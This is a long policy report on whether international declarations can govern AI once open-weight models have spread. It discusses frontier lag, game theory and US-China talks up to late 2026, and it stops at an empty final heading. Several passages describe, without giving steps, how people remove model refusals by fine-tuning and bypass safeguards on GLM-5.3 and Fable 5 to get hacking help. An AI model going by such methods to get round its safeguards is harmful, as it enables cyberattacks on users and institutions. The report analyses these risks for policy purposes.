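# International AI agreements after the spread of open-weight models: game theory, the cryptography precedent and enforcement

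## What are open-weight models, and what could states agree about them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Well-known examples include DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, three families of models from Chinese companies. Developers all over the world build on them, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes. American and European companies publish such models too. Governments have spent several years discussing common rules for advanced AI, but many commentators now think open-weight models have made those discussions outdated, since nobody can recall a file from every computer that holds a copy. They often cite the US controls on cryptography exports in the 1990s as a failed attempt to stop the same kind of spread. Whether they are right depends on what governments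 want to control.

### Weights, training and running a model

Chatbots and coding assistants run on neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. To answer a request, the computer does multiplications and additions using these weights. The weights hold what the model has learned, so whoever has them can run the model and alter it.

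Training sets the weights. Developers feed the network enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries. "Compute" usually means the chips and computing work used to train or run a model.

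Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 240 years on a single chip. The finished model is a file of about 61 gibibytes, roughly the size of a big video game, and it runs on one data-centre chip. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

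Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but not everyone can run them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and adapting these models takes substantial compute and skill. They expect the danger of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

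Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for instance on a hospital's X-ray images, and costs far less than building one. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who holds the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. They believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can therefore only make the process tedious. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, as Tse and colleagues note.

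Distillation is the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation spreads existing abilities but does not directly advance the best models, because it needs a stronger model to copy. The student can learn from the teacher's outputs without access to its weights, so keeping a model's weights private slows the spread of its abilities but does not completely stop it.

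### Closed, open-weight and open source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has public weights, whatever else the developer holds back. People often call such models "open source", but most do not meet the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*, which reserves the term for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Meta's Llama models, for example, fall short because they came with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

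The difference matters a lot to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model but little to a government that wants to control one, because anyone with the weights can run the model and change it. Licences do not help governments much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

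### What a developer can do after release

In June 2026 the US government inadvertently showed how much control remains over a closed model after its release. The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

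Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration feared hostile actors could get round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests before the main model answers them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier works against this technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on harmless coding work. Anthropic restored public access on July 1. In under three weeks, one company had withdrawn a model worldwide, changed its protections and put it back. It could also watch for attacks in the meantime, because it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study them.

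Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were within reach of many weaker models. The ones it tested included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. A letter to Moonshot could not have recalled the Kimi weights that people had already downloaded.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that after release it could neither add protections nor revoke access. Before release, its staff therefore fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might. The company published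 the original only after concluding that even the altered versions stayed below its threshold for "High" capability.

Only a few weak controls remain once a model's weights are published. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this holds back many casual users, though a determined user can find the file elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it, and those who like the flaw will not. The developer also cannot see who is running the model or for what purpose. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because the owner of a closed model can publish its weights later, but nobody can close an open one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

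Closed weights could also become public if a thief copied and posted them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Training, publication and use

An agreement between states could govern the training of new models, the publication of weights, or the use of models. Arguments about "controlling AI" tend to conflate the three, though states may well be able to control some and not others.

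A rule on training might cap the compute used for a single model, or require developers to run safety tests before they continue. It would apply to the organisations that can assemble tens of thousands of chips. A rule on publication would have a narrower target, because the holder of the weights decides only once to publish them. States could require certain tests before that decision, or forbid publication of models above some level of ability. They currently have no common standard, and Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model of the kind that another company considered too dangerous to release openly. Rules on use would have to reach everybody who runs a model. A government might ban some applications outright, or make companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are.

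Fine-tuning and distillation don't fit neatly into this division. Fine-tuning is technically training, but anyone with the weights and modest hardware can do it, so to a regulator it looks much more like use. Distillation uses access to an existing model to create a new one. A rule that covered only publication would miss it, because the owner of the existing model may never have published it.

### Declarations, binding agreements and verification

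States can also choose how firmly to commit themselves. A declaration is a public statement of shared aims, with no binding duty, inspection or penalty behind it. Nine governments and nine companies signed a recent example, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on November 9, 2026. The signatories include France, Japan and the United Kingdom, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The United States and China did not sign. Developers commit to building mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", but they only "acknowledge the risk" of safeguards being removed, which is mostly a problem of open-weight models. A developer could honestly promise little more, because it loses control of a model once the weights are released. Although the declaration often uses the word "commit", it sets no penalty for signatories that do nothing and creates no body to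 check whether they act.

A binding agreement, usually a treaty, places duties on its parties under international law, but it may not provide any way to check that they comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit chemical plants and count what they find. Verification means checking whether another party is complying. It can include inspections, satellite pictures, compulsory records or instruments on the equipment itself.

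### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The value of a promise without inspection depends on what each party would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides terms for describing this. The players are the people, companies or states making the choices. A strategy is a player's plan of action. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

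Suppose Ruth and Omar meet every Monday at nine. Each can come on time or ten minutes late. If both are on time, they finish early, which both like best. Someone who comes late gets ten more minutes at the desk, which is pleasant enough, but someone who comes on time and has to wait gets nothing. The table lists Ruth's payoff first and Omar's second.

| | Omar on time | Omar late |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth on time** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
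| **Ruth late** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two of the four outcomes are equilibria. When both are on time, either Ruth or Omar would drop from 3 to 2 by coming late. When both are late, Ruth would drop from 2 to 0 by coming on time alone, so the lateness continues even though both would prefer that they both be on time. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a poor outcome for everyone.

Omar and Ruth could easily stop coming late. If Omar says, "Let's both really start at nine," and Ruth believes him, neither has a reason to be late, so they need no fines or attendance register. A declaration between states can work the same way if the payoffs are similar. But if the payoff for being late when the other is punctual were 4 instead of 2, Omar's suggestion would achieve nothing, because each would do better by being late whatever the other did. Game theorists call that situation the prisoner's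 dilemma, and many people believe that states competing over AI are in it.

The payoffs states face may depend on whether an agreement covers a model's training, publication or use, and on whether the model already exists. Before a model is built, governments could in principle agree on any of the three. Once its weights are public, the training and publication have already happened. That leaves its use, but no government has counted the machines that hold copies.

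## How far have open-weight models spread, and how far behind the best are they?

Downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open-weight models, are the closest we have to a count of copies. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading text models there. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had reached 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million, though American models had led until July 2025.

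In August, Fortune (2026) reported a far higher figure for Qwen, more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million in February, a pace that would give less than a billion in six months. Qwen may have kept growing quickly, but the newer count probably also includes many more models, since Alibaba has published over 460.

### Downloads, derivatives and commercial use

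Both figures measure downloads, not users. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one. Downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, aren't counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public counts are less precise. Even those records don't include copies that users pass to each other.

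About three quarters of downloads are of small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or weights. In February six small Qwen models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as everything published by six other developers, including Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. Kimi, GLM and the main DeepSeek models are too large for most people to run at home, so download counts probably understate how much they matter.

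Derivatives, the fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions of a model that people publish, give a better idea of how many people work with a model after downloading it. In August 2026 Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, and developers were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba, whose count is not limited to Hugging Face, reports over 300,000. Many derivatives are trivial, and companies that adapt a model for their own use seldom publish the result. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies and anything with five downloads or fewer, and by their count Qwen still accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February.

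For commercial use, the best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many different models. It measures volume in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek also took first place in the number of requests, which Google had held for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily between models, and its figures omit firms that contract directly with OpenAI or run Qwen in their own data centres.

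Mozilla's survey of developers found more even use, with 79% using open models, 71% using closed ones and half using both. But open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had given up on open models mostly cited the work of running them, not cost or legal compliance.

### Measuring the frontier lag

The frontier lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model that did as well on the same tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Other well-known releases had longer lags: 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's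 Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

By December 3, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. A lag measured at release is fixed, but a lag measured to the current date, like this one, grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Some of the disagreement between published estimates comes from this difference in counting.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from a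 simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The simulated network had no defenders, so none of these results shows that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

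In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would follow. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model was strong at building complete attacks on software without human help, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on an index of cyber tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165. Writing in October, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, but it is about five if counted from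 March to GLM-5.3's release in August. Open-weight models therefore came close to matching the April jump within the usual time.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by half a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the best American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection.

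CAISI scores models like students in an exam, estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

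The gap was very uneven across individual tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

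On the first two tests, all three models score close to the maximum, so there is little room for a gap to show. The questions are also public, so developers can train on similar ones or accidentally include the questions themselves in the training data. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are private, though a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the gap it found. For a government that wants to know what a model can do on unfamiliar work, eight months is the more believable figure.

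The lag also depends on the kind of work. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 about level with a closed model from December 2025 overall but with one from February 2026 in hacking, so it lagged less in that dangerous field than in general. Kimi K3 lagged more in hacking than in general. By Raschka's general measure it was only about three months behind at release, and Mozilla reports that it took first place in a public ranking for building websites. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models did so in about 20 of them. Open-weight models also do badly at some ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart report that they struggled with realistic tasks from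 Epoch AI's own work, even when the tasks were well defined.

All these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's release. As Raschka points out, developers may have had the same ability in-house for months by then, so the lag behind the most advanced models may be longer than any published estimate. Among publicly available models, most 2026 estimates of the lag fall between two and eight months. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index since January is four months.

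### Why nobody can undo a release

A published model is an ordinary set of files. It runs without a password from the developer or an internet connection, and every copy can be copied again. This copying is often legal. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek and Qwen among the models whose licences let anyone use, alter, sell and redistribute them. Kimi K3's licence is stricter and requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but courts have tested few such terms. Many derivatives contain a complete but altered copy of the weights under another name, so a search for the original files would not find them.

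Safeguards are less durable than the abilities they restrain. The only safeguards that come with a model's files are its trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. Refusal training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge, without erasing it, and AISI describes the training as often easy to reverse. Even a model that withstands every cleverly worded request is no safer against fine-tuning, because its user can alter the model itself, as CAISI (2026) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattack data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, may help more because the model then has less dangerous ability to unlock.

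Some users would not need to alter a model to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but in government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards similarly did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Running a large model and a small one

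A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to the chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If each parameter takes up half a byte, which is heavy but common compression, the weights need 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips on which CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them would hold the weights but leave almost no room for the text the model is working on. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the user needs two servers, with 16 chips and 2,256 gigabytes. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that comes to $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. At a full byte per parameter, the weights would take 2,800 gigabytes and the user would need a third server.

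Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, with room for other programs. Kimi K3 is 350 times as large.

Models that run on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones. On a widely used index of general ability, Mozilla found the best open-weight model only three points behind the closed leader in September 2026. The best that fits on one server was ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single data-centre chip was 23 below. Most of the billions of downloads are of small models, while the lag of a few months applies to models that need a rack of expensive chips.

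Hardware is still a weak barrier to someone who needs a large model only briefly, because renting two servers for a weekend would cost about $2,300 at the rate assumed above. Using a company that hosts the model and charges by the token is even cheaper. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested them against. But the customer gives up the privacy of running the model alone, and the hosting company can close the account.

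### Released models and future models

Someone with the weights of Kimi K3 can run it, fine-tune it and use it to train smaller models. Training a better successor from scratch is much harder. Sixteen chips can run Kimi K3, but a leading developer trains on tens or hundreds of thousands. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The weights also don't show how the model was trained. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the developers of closed models may gain a further advantage by training directly on feedback from their users.

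Released models, whose weights are already public, therefore need separate treatment from future models, which developers have yet to train or publish. Copying makes released models practically permanent, but it does not by itself produce new ones. Open-weight models have kept up because several well-equipped companies keep training new models and publishing the weights. The lag could grow if those companies lost access to chips or stopped publishing.

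A released model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but the harm it can do depends on how well its targets defend themselves. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. Each attack stops working once a user installs the fixed version, but if the user never updates, it will work just as well in five years, however outdated GLM-5.3 may be by then.

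The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different targets, since a browser that updates itself may be safe within days, while hospital equipment can run old software for years. Biology is harder to defend, because no update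 can protect the whole population from a new pathogen overnight.

A closed model can become open-weight quickly. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version and reported their first results on July 23. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have postponed the release, changed the model or kept it closed.

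## Why do commentators say that declarations cannot control AI development?

People who dismiss international declarations on AI often begin with the permanence of released models. The full argument has four premises, and different people defend different ones:

1. Nobody can recall published weights, a point that Tse and colleagues make.
2. The published models are capable enough to matter. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, warned in November 2026 that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
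3. People and states outside a declaration can go on developing from these models. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, quote the columnist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that China, Russia and many other rivals have no plans to stop developing advanced AI.
4. A declaration puts no cost on those who ignore it. McBride and Thierer expect states to cheat whenever their security or prosperity is at stake.

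The conclusion is that declarations cannot control AI development.

Of these people, only McBride and Thierer say that declarations cannot control AI development. They also oppose binding treaties, because inspectors would need deep access to companies' models, data and code, and McBride and Thierer doubt that any government would get it. Tse and colleagues want developers to manage the risks before they release a model. Bessent wants American companies to stay ahead. He didn't single out open-weight models, but most of China's best-known models are open-weight.

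### How well the premises hold

Nobody can recall published weights, but this applies only to models already published. Before Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online, a promise to other companies or a request from the Chinese government might have changed its plans.

The published models are capable enough to do harm, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show. But the claim that declarations cannot control AI development requires them to be good enough to help somebody build better models, which is much harder. Distillation alone would not be enough, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

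Released models could also help by doing some of the research. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that AI researchers increasingly find that their own models speed up work on the next ones. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model that could plan and code experiments would get similar help, but would still need chips to run the experiments and train the resulting model.

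Outsiders can easily fine-tune released models, but few can train a leading one. McBride and Thierer acknowledged in January 2025 that the cost of training one was prohibitive for many countries and companies, but thought this was "changing rapidly". Since then, matching the abilities of older models has become cheap, partly because of distillation, but building a new leading system has not.

According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 82% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States or China. If both governments signed a declaration and meant it, it would cover nearly everyone who can train a leading model, but not the millions of people who can adapt one. Neither government signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

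Declarations have no penalties by definition, yet governments often behave as if signing one had consequences. McBride and Thierer mention that China refused to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. A government would have little reason to refuse if it could sign anything and then ignore it without consequence.

Some refusals to sign are probably gestures to voters, but officials also worry that non-binding promises will become binding. In September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that talks with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His warning makes sense only if talks can sometimes lead to rules. Still, the main penalty for breaking a declaration is embarrassment, which does not deter a ransomware gang.

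### From released models to new ones

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose every company able to train a leading model stopped publishing weights. Criminals could keep using existing copies of Kimi K3. But a year later, the best open-weight model would probably be an adapted version of an existing one, while closed models would have had another year of development. States would have no more control over released models than before, but almost no new ones would be released.

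The argument therefore requires a fifth premise, that people outside a declaration can train the next generation of models themselves. Download counts are very weak evidence for this. Whether it is true depends on which companies have the chips, data and engineers, and on whether those companies want to publish their models.

The argument also conflates two separate problems, the permanence of copies and the lack of penalties. Even a treaty with inspectors would struggle to control released models because copies are permanent, but their permanence does not hinder an agreement about models that nobody has trained yet. The lack of penalties weakens a declaration about any model, open or closed. Penalties are not always enough either, since the US cryptography controls that commentators often cite failed despite having the force of law.

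The premises support a narrower conclusion, which is that a declaration cannot control how people use released models if those people don't want to comply.

### Declarations since 2023

The series of international AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

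At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was one of them, but China's government did not sign the summit's ministerial statement.

Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, McBride and Thierer wrote that its organisers intended to start on more binding requirements. The summit instead produced another non-binding statement. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A year later in New Delhi, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that again relied on voluntary measures.

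The Bletchley summit had some practical results. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, now called AISI and CAISI, and much of the best evidence on the frontier lag comes from them. The countries at the summit also backed the international scientific report that Bengio leads. But the institutes started with little power, and McBride and Thierer report that companies refused to give the institutes early access to models.

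The companies' promises in Seoul are harder to assess. Each company promised to stay below an intolerable level of risk but sets that level itself, so the promise is difficult to break. Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on a risk-management framework for open-weight models, in keeping with the spirit of its promise, but it also published GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues easily got past.

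The governments did not ask anyone to slow AI development in any of their summit statements, so its very rapid progress since Bletchley doesn't mean that they broke their word.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on September 12, 2026, arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. Leaders of several other AI companies made similar calls that weekend. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading developers have signed a statement asking for the tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

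A declaration could help define a slower pace of AI development, but it could not check that companies complied or turn the definition into law. According to Leicht, companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means, for example a limit on what new models can do or on the share of compute that goes into developing them. Somebody would then have to check that they complied. Amodei suggested independent evaluators inside each company, with access to its unreleased models, logs and internal messages. Finally, the government would have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation between competitors, turn the standard into law and eventually extend it to other countries.

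Leicht also warned that if even one major developer refused to join, the risk would be almost as great as before. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, said that the science of verification is at an early stage, so nobody yet knows exactly what outsiders could check.

Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that President Donald Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and considered the Justice Department the main guardrail. Bessent said that AI companies were responsible for their own systems and could slow down whenever they liked, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Chinese-language report of a television interview. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. The companies would need an agreement to avoid this, and an agreement between rivals could itself break US competition law.

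China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". The commerce ministry saw his essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan remarks that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher, gave a reason for doing so, arguing that an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security.

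Amodei's essay also asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The complaint is reasonable, because on those terms China would stay behind and get little in return. Supporters of chip limits could answer that the United States will agree to slow down only if it feels safely ahead. Each position makes sense for the country that holds it, which is part of why an agreement is hard to reach.

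Singer doubts that China's refusal is permanent. He thinks it probably reflects the rivalry with the United States and may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

These answers had little to do with released models. Trump wanted to preserve American leadership, and the Chinese ministries suspected an attempt to hold their country back. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, mentioned China's open models, but as products that compete with Anthropic's. Amodei's proposal concerned models that companies had yet to build, and the objections to it would have applied even if every model were closed.

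### The Washington summit and the November dialogue

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit 11 days after the essay. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had already set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during trade talks between September 20 and 23. They agreed to hold the next session by the end of November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

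Both governments confirmed these plans after the visit, but neither accepted a limit on training, publishing or using models. Mills reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

The American and Chinese governments used different names for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's English statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. More seriously, the White House did not define an incident. According to Stan, the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but that could cover anything from an escaped AI agent to a stolen model.

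On November 10 Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear a week later who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

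Trump and Xi met on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The next day, Bessent reported a more specific pledge that AI should not be able to launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge also covers only one use of AI and does not restrict the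 training or publication of models.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised second session. Bessent, who leads the American side, was in Shenzhen, but the agreements he described afterwards were between Trump and Xi. On November 24, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as planned for November. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the session. Either way, the results reported from Shenzhen were undefined guardrails and the military pledge, with no common testing method or threshold for alerts.

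Three days before the leaders met, the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, as Amodei had also requested. The restriction has legal force and does not need China's consent.

### What declarations can do without controlling anything

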